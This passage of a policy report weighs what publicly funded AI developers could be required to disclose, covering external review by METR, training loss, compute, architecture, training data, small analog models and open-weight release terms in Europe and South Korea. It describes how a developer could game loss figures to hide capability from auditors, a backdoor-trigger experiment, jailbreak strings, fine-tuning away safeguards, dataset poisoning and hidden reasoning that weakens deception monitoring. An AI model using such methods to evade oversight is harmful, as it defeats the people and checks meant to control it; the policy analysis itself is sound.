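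Since then, Anthropic has given reviewers more access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that in October the company began letting six METR staff use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team does, and gave up any veto over their published risk analysis. For the investigation of the four break-ins, Anthropic agreed to let its employees share confidential information with METR, initially for eight weeks.

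Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people for the job, its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. There is evidence for each point. METR itself disclosed the social ties. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of the team that studied Anthropic's research speed had declined a job offer from the company, though a colleague without that conflict checked the member's work. Partway through the same project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access by criticizing redactions.

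METR's findings still have value. Its reviewers publicly criticized Anthropic's evidence several times, which a captured reviewer would be unlikely to do. But a reviewer that depends on the company's goodwill has a reason to be lenient, and the public can't tell how lenient it has been.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises a different objection, that researchers can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on the private judgment of a few evaluators. Nobody has settled methods yet for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, so other scientists need to see and debate the evidence behind a verdict. The argument is strongest for methods, scores and descriptions of incidents, which usually pose little danger, and much weaker for the transcripts of a weapons test.

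A disclosure condition could partly answer both objections. The agency, not the company, would choose the reviewers and pay them from a fee on all recipients of the support. The agreement would guarantee the reviewers access for as long as the support lasts, and a company that denied them access would lose its land or computing time. The company could request redactions on listed grounds, such as attack instructions or unpatched flaws, but it could not block the verdict or remove a finding because it was embarrassing. The reviewers would publish their verdict and the parts of every test that are safe to release, and say whether the withheld evidence made the company look better or worse than the public evidence did.

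## Which facts about architecture and training can be made public?

Facts about how a developer built a model can help officials judge how fast AI is improving and which companies to watch, but some of these facts would also help other people build a similar model. Totals, such as the computing power used in a training run or its cost, are the safest to publish, and the full training recipe is the most dangerous. For architecture and the sources of training data, the risk depends on how detailed the disclosure is.

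### Training loss

Training loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. AI companies rarely publish it, but in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's record since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The record covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate." The developer gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate." The loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, which is 0.69 for a probability of 50 percent and 2.3 for 10 percent. The developer averages this over many pieces of text that the model didn't see in training:

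loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Here n is the number of pieces, and each p is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next.

OpenAI used its own computer code as the test text. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for METR, from the results for 13 models, that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the right answer rose by about 2 percent a year at the old rate, compared with about 17 percent at the new one.

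Outsiders learned from this that OpenAI's progress had sped up, but not how. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. He proposed that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI well enough.

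The acceleration may reflect OpenAI's circumstances more than AI progress in general. The forum user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of saved-up research at once. If so, the industry may not be moving seven times faster. Other measures of AI capability also show no similar break in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use longer answers.

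Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on December 4 by publishing his own company's loss record and explaining why loss would make a poor limit by itself. It ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for doing tasks well. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the OpenAI figures that Kaplan used, with scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests:

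| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. It could also push companies toward heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment.

### Checking the numbers

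Kaplan also objected that loss is easy to game. A developer can change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, with almost no drawback, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026). *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z assigns it a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

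An auditor would notice that trick at once. But the developer could instead train the model to give some rare symbol a probability of one in a million. If that symbol made up 1 percent of the test text, the average loss would rise by about 0.13, enough to hide ten months of progress at OpenAI's recent pace. Larsen and colleagues say auditors would have to read the training algorithms and datasets to catch such tricks, and perhaps train the model briefly to bring out hidden abilities. The loss can therefore be made public, but someone has to inspect how the model was trained to know whether the figure reflects its real ability.

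Losses are also hard to compare between companies because their models split text into pieces differently. Suppose one model treats "chocolate" as a single piece with a loss of 1.2, and another splits it into three pieces with losses that add up to 1.2. Both predicted the word equally well, but the second has an average loss of only 0.4 per piece. Marin's *perplexity gap analysis* avoids this problem by dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, which gives both models the same score.

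A government testing body could choose the text used to measure a model's loss, keep it secret so that nobody trains on it, and run the test itself. Inspect, a testing tool documented in UK AISI's *Perplexity*, can already calculate loss if the tester has access to the model's probabilities. A disclosure condition should require that access for the pretrained model, since later training changes the probabilities. Officials could then use loss as a warning sign, but they should never treat a high loss as proof that a model is weak.

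### Computing and cost

On the same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish revealed another closely guarded total. The company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the state of the art, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). California's SB 53 uses that number to define a frontier model, so the threshold alone would miss some very capable models. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers since June.

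This is a good example of oversight value, because a single published total exposed a weakness in a law. Rivals also learned from it that a strong model can cost less than they thought. On the assumptions in the earlier 100 MW example, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours, or roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. A company that had expected to need a billion dollars might now try to build such a model, but it would still have to work out the method.

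Spending figures are easy to misread, so a disclosure condition should specify which expenses to count. In December 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model cost about $5.6 million. Many readers took this for the whole cost, but it covered only the final training and left out the research and experiments before it.

Totals reveal more when combined. Raschka wanted to see OpenAI's loss plotted against the computing used in training, which would show how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from more chips. This would be very useful to a regulator, but also to a spy choosing which company to steal from. As with energy figures, the regulator could get this data first and publish it later.

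### Architecture

An overseer who knows a model's size, even as a rounded number, can judge how hard it would be to use a stolen copy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so a thief would need at least 13 of them to load the whole model. A model with 20 billion weights would fit on a single chip.

The architecture also affects monitoring. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers search this text for signs of deception. Researchers have built experimental models that do more of their reasoning in internal numbers, which people can't read. If a developer adopts such a design, the public should know, because this important safety method becomes less useful. Disclosing only whether a model uses such a design would help rivals very little.

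Developers of open-weight models have already made many complete designs available to rivals. DeepSeek described V3's architecture in a technical report, and Moonshot, another Chinese company, used a similar one for Kimi K2 in July 2025. Publishing a standard architecture therefore adds little to what people know. But developers should protect a new component that saves a lot of computing, as they should the rest of the recipe. The EU's AI Act sensibly requires most developers of general-purpose models to document the architecture, the number of weights and the training compute, and to give these to the AI Office on request, but it doesn't require them to publish this information.

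### How methods spread

A better training method works like extra computing power. If it halves the computing power needed to train a model, everyone who learns the method can do a $100 million training run for $50 million. A company that still spends $100 million can train a model that would have cost $200 million before.

Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of text prediction had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost $1 million after about four and a half years. Progress may be faster now, since McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain in capabilities to better algorithms.

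The average doesn't show how much the gains differed between big and small developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, attributes most of the gains between 2012 and 2023 to the switch to the transformer, the architecture behind today's chatbots. The transformer's advantage over the older design grows with the amount of computing used, so developers of small models gained much less.

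Published methods can spread within months. In late 2024, the researcher Keller Jordan released Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights, after using it to set records in a public contest to train a small model quickly. In February 2025, Moonshot reported that Muon needed about half the computation of the standard method. Moonshot then used a modified version to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights.

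Keeping a training method secret doesn't always delay others for long. OpenAI kept the training method for o1 secret when it previewed the model in September 2024. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which matched o1 on several tests, and published its training method. Within days, a team at Berkeley had reproduced the method's basic effect in a small model for about $30. But the team taught the model only simple number puzzles, and the $30 didn't include the cost of training the original model, whose weights Alibaba had made public.

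### Who gains from a recipe

Publishing a pretraining recipe mostly helps states and companies that already have large clusters. If a method halves the cost of training, a criminal group with $1 million can do what used to take $2 million, which is still far too little for a frontier model, but a government with $100 million may now be able to build one. Publication would therefore add few actors to n in the earlier formula, though some of them could do enormous harm.

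Recipes for later training are more dangerous when small groups have them. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model could follow a published recipe to make it better at breaking into computers, for a tiny fraction of the cost of pretraining. A condition should keep such recipes out of public reports even if a large developer would find the method unimpressive.

Some people have argued that publishing training methods is safe if governments monitor every cluster large enough to use them. The forum user backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) thinks Anthropic's compute figure undermines this argument, because clusters too small to attract attention may be enough to use the methods. A reply points out that McCandlish was talking about most of the year's models, so the strongest may have taken more compute. Either way, monitoring clusters by size leaves less room for error than it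 seemed to in November.

Keeping recipes secret also carries a risk. Larsen and colleagues warn that if companies agree to a limit on loss but keep doing research, they will accumulate unused methods. A thief could steal them all at once and catch up quickly. Auditors should leave recipes on the developers' servers, as they would with instructions for attacks, to avoid creating another target for theft.

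### Training data

A list of data sources can show whether a developer trained on private messages, pirated books or papers on making viruses more dangerous. It can also show whether the training data included the answers to a safety test, which would make the score meaningless. Rivals learn much less from the list, because most developers use the same public websites. The valuable secrets are the proportions of each source and the filters that remove poor text, which are part of the training recipe.

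The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Under the European Commission's template, developers list their main datasets and the largest 10 percent of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content. Smaller developers can list fewer domains. The summary doesn't have to name individual documents, so a publisher can't use it to determine whether a particular book was in the data, but can learn from it which companies to ask.

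Too much detail would help saboteurs. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) showed that $60 would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01 percent of a popular image dataset. This was possible because the dataset's creators had published the exact address of every image. The EU's list is safer because it covers large sites, which an attacker can't usually buy. Developers should also disclose only the topics of the material they filtered out, since a list of the papers they considered too dangerous would show someone planning an attack what to read.

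### What companies disclose now

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by academic researchers, scores AI companies on 100 kinds of disclosure. The average score was about 40 in the December 2025 edition, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers concluded that transparency had got worse, though part of the fall may come from tougher questions and newly added companies. Companies were especially secretive about training data and training compute.

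OpenAI and Anthropic have since released some of these facts voluntarily, but they can stop at any time. A government could make continued disclosure a condition of public support. It should specify the facts it wants rather than a minimum score on the index, because a company could reach the score by disclosing facts that are easier to release and still hide its training compute.

### Small "analog" models

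Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose that every developer of a frontier model also release an "analog," a model with 0.5 to 5 percent as many weights. The developer would build the analog with a similar architecture and the same data, train it to imitate the large model, and publish its weights within one to three months of the large model's release. Outside researchers could then develop safety methods on the analog, and the developer could apply them to the full model.

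Researchers can examine the analog's internals and experiment on it, which they can't do with a report. The proposal depends on whether the results carry over to the model the analog stands in for. Upadhyay and colleagues cite an experiment on a model with half a billion weights and a hidden trigger for bad behavior. Researchers found a change to the model's internal calculations that disabled the trigger, then translated the change for models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights. In those larger models, the trigger had worked nearly every time before the change and worked less than 5 percent of the time after it. Upadhyay and colleagues also cite an experiment in which changes carried over from models with 1 or 3 billion weights to one with 8 billion.

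These results are encouraging, but the larger model was at most eight times the size of the smaller one. Under the proposal, it would be 20 to 200 times the size. A frontier model may also have dangerous abilities that its analog lacks, leaving researchers with nothing to study. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty.

They estimate that an analog with 8 billion weights would cost $92,759, including $70,053 for 5,700 chip-hours of initial training. That looks far too low if the developer uses the same data. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each piece of text, and large models commonly learn from about 15 trillion pieces. At the chip speed assumed earlier, this would take about 500,000 chip-hours, or $6 million at the same hourly price, which a frontier developer could still easily afford.

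A larger problem is that the analog could reveal the methods the developer wants to protect. Upadhyay and colleagues say the mandate would preserve proprietary methods, but they also want developers to release the training scripts or equivalent documentation. Even without these, anyone who downloads the weights can examine the architecture. A developer could leave out its newest components, but the analog would then represent the large model less accurately.

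Attackers could also practice on the analog. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues found strings of text that got small open-weight models to answer dangerous requests, and some of the strings also worked on hosted chatbots such as ChatGPT. An analog trained to imitate a particular chatbot might be even more useful for finding such strings. Under the proposal, the analog would undergo a security evaluation before release, but if the evaluators miss a problem, the developer can't recall the weights.

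A government that provides public computing time could first try the idea on a smaller scale by asking one developer to share an analog with approved researchers on a secure server. The developer would then test the researchers' safety methods on the full model, at 20 times the size. If most of the methods fail there, there is little reason to publish the weights of any analog.

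## What happens when public money requires open weights?

Some governments already ask for the weights of the full model instead of a small analog. The European Union and South Korea give developers free computing time and expect open-weight models in return. Officials mainly want local companies and agencies to have a capable model that no foreign supplier can switch off. Open weights also let outside researchers examine the model, but they give the same access to people who want to misuse it.

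### Europe's two competitions

In February 2026, the European Commission opened the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition to build a large European model. The single winner would get up to 2.5 percent of the capacity of EuroHPC, the EU's network of public supercomputers, for one year. The model had to have at least 400 billion weights and comply with the AI Act. It also had to follow open science principles, "including open weights and architecture," according to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026). A company under EU control had to lead each bid.

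In June, the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, and promised an openly available model in all 24 official EU languages (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, said the model would be fully open-source and reproducible (Marchandon, *Italy's Domyn to launch open source frontier AI model within a year*, Reuters). Reproducing a model requires its training recipe and data as well as its weights, so Sharka may have offered more than the Commission asked for. By October, the consortium was planning a model with about 500 billion weights, to be released in 2027 (葉, *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘*, 2026).

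The prize is generous for public support but small next to what leading developers spend. EuroHPC's biggest machines together have roughly 50,000 AI chips, and 2.5 percent of these would be 1,250. Over a year, that comes to about 11 million chip-hours, worth $22 million at $2 an hour. At the chip speed assumed earlier, which is optimistic for the network's older machines, the winner could do about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations:

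1,250 chips × 8,760 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁵

A conventional model with 500 billion weights would need almost three times as many operations to learn from 15 trillion pieces of text. This may be why the Commission suggested a "mixture of experts," a design that uses only some of the weights for each piece of text. If the model used 40 billion weights for each piece, training would take about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations.

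That is well below the 10²⁵ operations at which the AI Act presumes a systemic risk. A developer could therefore comply with the Act without doing the risk assessments it requires for systemic-risk models. Below the threshold, the Act even exempts developers of open-weight models from some of the documentation that others must prepare. The Commission can still designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, but this would prevent little harm unless it happened before the weights were released.

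The European Commission's announcements don't name a license, set a release date or explain what the winner should do if the model turns out to be dangerous, though applicants also had to follow a more detailed guide. The Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) says only that open models are expected to be widely available to public bodies, scientists and businesses across Europe. *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge*, from the trade group European DIGITAL SME Alliance, summarizes the requirement as "broad community access." A developer could provide that through a hosted service, but making the weights open means letting others download them.

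An earlier EU competition, the Large AI Grand Challenge, required winners to either release their model under an open-source license for non-commercial use or publish their research findings, according to CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*. The Commission announced the four winning start-ups in 2024, and they shared €1 million and 8 million hours of chip time, according to LUMI, a supercomputing center in Finland. Each had a year to train a model with at least 30 billion weights. A winner with a dangerous model could have kept the weights private and published its findings instead, though officials don't seem to have offered the choice for safety reasons.

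The choice mattered little for safety because the models were small. A winner that used its 2 million hours on Italy's Leonardo supercomputer could do about 9 × 10²³ operations, less than a tenth of the EU threshold. One of the four, the Latvian company Tilde, published a model with 30 billion weights in September 2025. The Commission has since raised the minimum model size more than tenfold, and its public terms no longer mention the option of publishing findings instead.

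### South Korea's credit for openness

South Korea considered openness when choosing which AI developers to support. In August 2025, its Ministry of Science and ICT picked five teams to build national AI models. The teams would share 200 billion won (about $150 million) in support, according to the Korea Times article *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project*. Three of them would each get to use 512 Nvidia B200 chips or 1,024 H100s. Asia Business Daily reported that the ministry gave high marks to the teams' plans to let other companies use the models commercially.

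The teams made these plans before training the models, so the ministry was rewarding promises to release models that nobody could yet test. It could have asked each team to promise release only if the finished model passed a safety test, and scored that promise as highly as an unconditional one.

The ministry eliminates teams as the project goes on. In its second evaluation, it gave 40 points for benchmark results, 35 for expert assessments and 25 for user evaluations. It dropped the start-up Motif Technologies even though Motif's model ranked tenth in the world on an independent index, the highest of any model from outside the United States and China, according to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026). The ministry thought Motif's model was less useful in practice. It praised LG AI Research's model for reliability and risk management, so it gave safety some weight,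 but it did not announce a minimum safety score.

The project originally aimed for 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) reports that the ministry was reviewing the whole plan in September 2026. The ministry now expects to pick two finalists in February 2027 and to start a separate 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) program for frontier models that March, according to *[COVER STORY] Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026).

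Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon told lawmakers that Korea needs the frontier program partly to respond to cybersecurity threats. A model that can find flaws in Korea's networks can find similar flaws in other countries' networks. The open licenses the ministry praised in 2025 would therefore be much riskier for the new models than for the old ones.

### Other publicly funded models

Publicly funded developers have released different things and called them open. OpenEuroLLM, a European project that trains models on public supercomputers, promises to release data, documentation, and training and testing code. It has trained a model with 9 billion weights and worked on one with 32 billion. In September 2025, Swiss universities published Apertus, which has up to 70 billion weights, along with its training code. For models of these sizes, the full training details probably add little to what a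 well-funded developer already knows.

In Japan, ABEJA planned to publish some of its code and models but keep private the version it had trained further for business tasks, according to NEDO, the agency that funds the work. This protects ABEJA's business more than the public. Developers usually use later training to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, so the earlier version may have no safeguards.

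Some developers try to control misuse through the license. In 2022, an international group of researchers published BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights trained on a French public supercomputer, under a license that forbade a list of harmful uses. A court could enforce those terms against a company that breaks them openly, but a criminal who has the weights can ignore them.

### Why weights differ from other disclosures

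A model with 500 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes. Someone with an ordinary 100-megabit connection could download it in about 11 hours. It would fit on seven H100 chips, which together cost about $14 an hour to rent at the price used earlier. A criminal group that could not afford $22 million of training could spend less than $100 to run the finished model for an afternoon.

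Once people have copied a model's weights, the developer can't get them back. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers. Within about a week, someone had posted them online, and Meta's takedown requests did not remove every copy. Leaked weights let whoever obtains them use the model's capabilities, while a leaked test report mostly just describes those capabilities.

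The developer also can't see how people use the copies. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations. The company noticed because the group was using its servers, and it banned the accounts and warned the victims. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, the victims would have had to detect the attacks themselves.

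Users can also remove the safeguards that a developer trains into the weights. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found that this takes only minutes and that current methods for preventing it are inadequate. Filters on the developer's servers don't help either, because a user who runs the model on their own computer can bypass them.

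Gomes replies that closed models have the same weakness. In 2023, researchers removed the safeguards of a hosted OpenAI model for less than 20 cents through the company's customization service. Hosting a model therefore isn't enough if customers can retrain it freely. But the company can inspect what customers train on, test the results and shut the service down. A developer that discovers a new danger in an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but people who want the dangerous one will keep it.

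### What tests of open-weight models have found

Open-weight models are usually less capable than the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that they trailed by about three months on average, compared with about a year in its 2024 estimate. As of late 2026, the best open-weight models come from China and are still some months behind. So if closed developers find a dangerous ability in their newest models, governments have perhaps a few months before an open-weight model has something similar.

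The lag also affects how much risk a public program adds. A Korean model that reached 95 percent of the leaders' performance would probably share many of their dangerous abilities, but releasing it would add little risk if similar open-weight models already existed. The Commission, however, wants its winner to outperform the best current systems. If EUROPA succeeds, there may be no comparable model to download, and publishing the weights would add a great deal of risk. A government that expects its program to lead the world can't easily assume that the resulting model will add nothing new.

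In September 2025, the U.S. Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common method to bypass safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the tested American models. The DeepSeek models were also weaker at cybersecurity tasks, so their poor safeguards were less dangerous than they would be in a stronger model.

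For an open-weight model, capability matters more than the refusal rate because users can remove the refusals. OpenAI therefore adapted the larger of its gpt-oss models for misuse before publishing them in August 2025, and concluded that even this version stayed below its threshold for high biological and cybersecurity risk. The result was reassuring, but OpenAI had an interest in reaching it because it wanted to publish the models.

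Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) reported that models trained this way resisted attempts to teach them about biological threats more than ten times as well as models with older safeguards. Filtering did not noticeably weaken the models' other abilities.

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is the most promising safeguard for open weights, because removing a model's refusals doesn't give it knowledge it never learned. However, O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use dangerous information given to them, for example through a search tool. Their models had only about 7 billion weights, and a much larger model might work out some of the missing facts. Filtering will probably help less with cyberattacks, since a model learns most of the skills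 it needs for them from ordinary programming material.

### The case for release

Safety researchers need to see inside models, but they can see only a hosted chatbot's answers. With the weights, a university team can trace how a model reaches a decision, test new safeguards and repeat an experiment years later. Companies sometimes retire hosted models or change them without notice, so other scientists can't always check results from those models. O'Brien and colleagues' work on filtering is an example of research on models that outsiders can download.

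Releasing weights also increases competition. Any company can run an open-weight model for the cost of the chips, which limits what the owners of closed models can charge. A hospital can use one without sending patient records to an outside company. Sharka makes a similar argument for EUROPA, which companies and governments could run on their own machines without paying for the model.

Officials in Europe and South Korea put national independence first, and recent events give them reason to. In June 2026, American export controls took two of Anthropic's models off the market for several weeks. Chinese models are not a safe alternative. Some open-weight licenses from Baidu, Tencent and MiniMax do not permit use in South Korea (김, 2026, *[AI는 지금] 중국 AI에 내준 안방…한국 이용 제한 현실로*). A Korean official said in October that China was also moving to control exports of its best models (조, 2026, *[2026 K-오픈소스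 AX] 과기정통부 “AI 인프라·모델·활용 경쟁력 강화로 3강 도약”*).

These events show why a country may want its own copy of a good model, but not why everyone else needs one. South Korea could keep the weights on secure government computers, let hospitals and companies use the model there, and give trusted agencies their own copies. That would make it as independent of Washington and Beijing as publishing the weights would. But poorer countries would lose out. According to research that Gomes cites, only 30 countries had public cloud centers with AI chips in 2024. For the others, a published model is often the only one they can adapt.

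Gomes also argues that restriction can make AI harder to oversee. If people can't get a good model openly, some will turn to unapproved tools, foreign providers or smuggled chips, and regulators will see less of what they do. Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69 percent of organizations suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden AI tools.

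People evade restrictions, but neither example involved a government withholding the weights of a dangerous model. The employees in the survey were using public chatbots, which would have been available whether or not other developers published their weights. The argument is strongest for ordinary uses. A translator who can't use EUROPA will probably use a Chinese model instead, and European officials will learn nothing about it. Someone who wants help with a virus gains nothing by switching if no other available model is good enough.

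Gomes does not defend release without controls. One option in *The Open-Weight Paradox* is to combine restrictions with monitored cloud services at subsidized prices, which would keep more users where officials can monitor them. A government that already gives away computing time could offer these services on the computers it has. Gomes prefers open weights combined with chips that can verify what is running on them, but most chips in use today lack this feature, so officials can't rely on it when they decide whether to publish a model next year.

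### How funding relates to openness

Some supporters of public funding hope it makes science more open. Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026), in *Open Science, Closed Models*, looked for a link between funding and openness in 104,226 scientific papers from 2018 to 2025. They used AI to classify each paper's funders from its acknowledgments, and to identify which of 590 AI models the paper cited and whether the scientists had used or modified them. They then compared papers from the same field and year, adjusting for length and any industry authors.

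Among papers with no identified funding, about 82 percent involved a model with open weights. The share was higher for papers with public funding, but not for those with private funding:

| Type of support | Difference in the share involving open weights |
|---|---|
| Public funding only | +5.0 percentage points |
| Public and private funding | +3.0 points |
| Private funding only | −0.3 points (no clear difference) |
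| Credits for a company's cloud or AI service | −3.8 points |
| Donated hardware or supercomputer time | +1.1 points |

The first three rows compare papers with those that had no identified funding. The last two rows show the further difference for papers that also had that kind of help.

These are associations, and Trišović and Sivaloganathan do not claim that the funding caused the difference. Scientists who prefer open models may be more likely to apply for public grants. Model size also explains part of the gap, since the difference for public funding falls to 2.0 points once model size is accounted for. The figure for credits is less certain because only 940 papers acknowledged them. Among papers whose authors' countries are known, that difference shrinks to 1.1 points and is no longer statistically clear.

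The study also measures which models scientists chose, not whether funded developers published their own, so it can't show that a condition like the EU's works. It is more useful for deciding what kind of support to give. A scientist with time on a public supercomputer can run any model available to download, but one with OpenAI credits can use them only on OpenAI's models. A government that wants scientists to use open models could give them computing time instead of credits, without requiring any developer to publish a dangerous model.

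### Four ways to write the condition

*FRG Call for Research Ideas Expanding the Toolkit for Frontier Model Releases*, from Georgetown University's CSET, notes that developers disagree widely about when to release a model and that few practices have general support. A government that pays for the training can decide this in the contract. It should do so before training starts, because afterward the developer will know which release decision benefits it.

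Suppose a developer uses $22 million of public computing time to train a model. Officials then give the model the virus test from the earlier example, where the danger threshold is 50 correct answers out of 100. The model answers 62 correctly with its safeguards removed.

*Unconditional release.* The developer has to publish the weights or repay the $22 million. Suppose it believes publication has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, nearly all of it to other people, but the developer would have to repay the $22 million itself. A developer that withheld the weights out of caution would therefore lose its support. At the very least, the contract should let officials waive the publication requirement without asking for the money back.

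Under a rule that allows release only below a tested threshold, the developer can't publish this model, because it scored 62 and the threshold is 50. Models that score slightly below the threshold are harder cases. Officials should leave the same 10-point margin for chance as before, plus a margin for improvements that users make after release. If they expect those improvements to add 10 points, they should allow publication only below 30. Open Philanthropy, a funder of safety research, has pointed out that researchers can't yet predict well how much later improvements will add, so this margin is partly a guess.

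A threshold also gives developers a reason to exaggerate how dangerous their models are, because a developer could then keep the weights, sell its model instead of giving it away, and still get the free computing time. Officials should therefore run the test themselves, and a developer that can't publish its weights should have to offer the model to local users through a hosted service at a fair price.

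Under *delayed release*, the developer hosts the model for a year and then publishes the weights. During that year, the developer can watch for misuse, and outside testers may discover abilities that the first tests missed. Companies could also use the model to find and patch software flaws before the weights are public, but the delay would help much less against a new virus. If the contract fixes the date in advance, the developer will have to publish the model that scored 62 even if no one has solved the problem. Officials should test the model again at the end of the year and be able to extend the delay.

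Under *research access without download*, the weights stay on a secure public computer, where approved researchers can examine them and run experiments but can't take them away. Even the model that scored 62 could be useful this way, because researchers could study why it is dangerous and test safeguards. Renting seven chips to run one copy all year would cost about $123,000, so a government could easily afford several copies.

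This is the safest option for a dangerous model, but it relies on good computer security. In May 2020, intruders broke into several European supercomputers, in some cases to mine cryptocurrency. Such machines are hard to guard against a foreign intelligence service because scientists from many institutions share them. The weights are also on these machines during training, so a developer needs strong protection for them even if it plans to publish them later. Research access alone would also disappoint companies that hoped to build products on the model.

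The best contract would combine these terms. All winners would give researchers secure access and offer the public a hosted service as soon as the safeguards worked. Winners could publish the weights after several months if the model still scored well below the threshold, and would owe nothing if officials refused permission. EUROPA is due in 2027 and South Korea's frontier program starts in March of that year, so both governments still have time to agree on such terms before any weights exist.

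## What do the rules on publicly funded research show?

Research funders have attached conditions to their money for decades, and these conditions can both require and restrict disclosure. A biologist with a grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, has to make the resulting papers free to read and plan how to share the data. But if the work could make a virus more dangerous, the biologist has to submit it for review first, and may have to withhold details or give up the experiment.

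### The duty to publish and share

Scientists with NIH money must send each accepted paper to PubMed Central, a free online archive, which releases it the day the journal publishes it. This rule took effect in July 2025, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of policy changes. Before then, scientists could delay the release by up to a year. Most grantees also have to file a data-sharing plan, and since October 2026 they have had to describe in their progress reports how they are carrying it out.

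NIH has to offer scientists little in return for accepting these conditions, because scientists build their careers on publishing. AI developers have the opposite incentive, since rivals can copy what they publish, so a government would have to offer them much more for the same openness.

Some of NIH's conditions make institutions disclose how they oversee risky work. An institution that does genetic engineering with NIH support must have a biosafety committee. Since June 2025, NIH has posted the names of committee members online and expected institutions to post the minutes of their meetings. Under the current rules, which have a draft replacement, institutions must also report exposures in high-containment laboratories immediately and most other significant problems within 30 days (NIH 2026). Anyone can request these reports under the Freedom of Information Act.

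Minutes and accident reports let outsiders see who approved an experiment and whether something went wrong, and they rarely help anyone make a weapon. A government could ask an AI developer that takes public support for similar records, such as a record of who approved the internal use of a new model and what objections they raised.

### The bird-flu papers

Dual-use research is work that people could use for good or harm. It became a policy problem in 2002, when scientists built a poliovirus from synthetic DNA. The U.S. government later created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts. The board, which faced its hardest case in 2011, could recommend changes to a paper but not order them.

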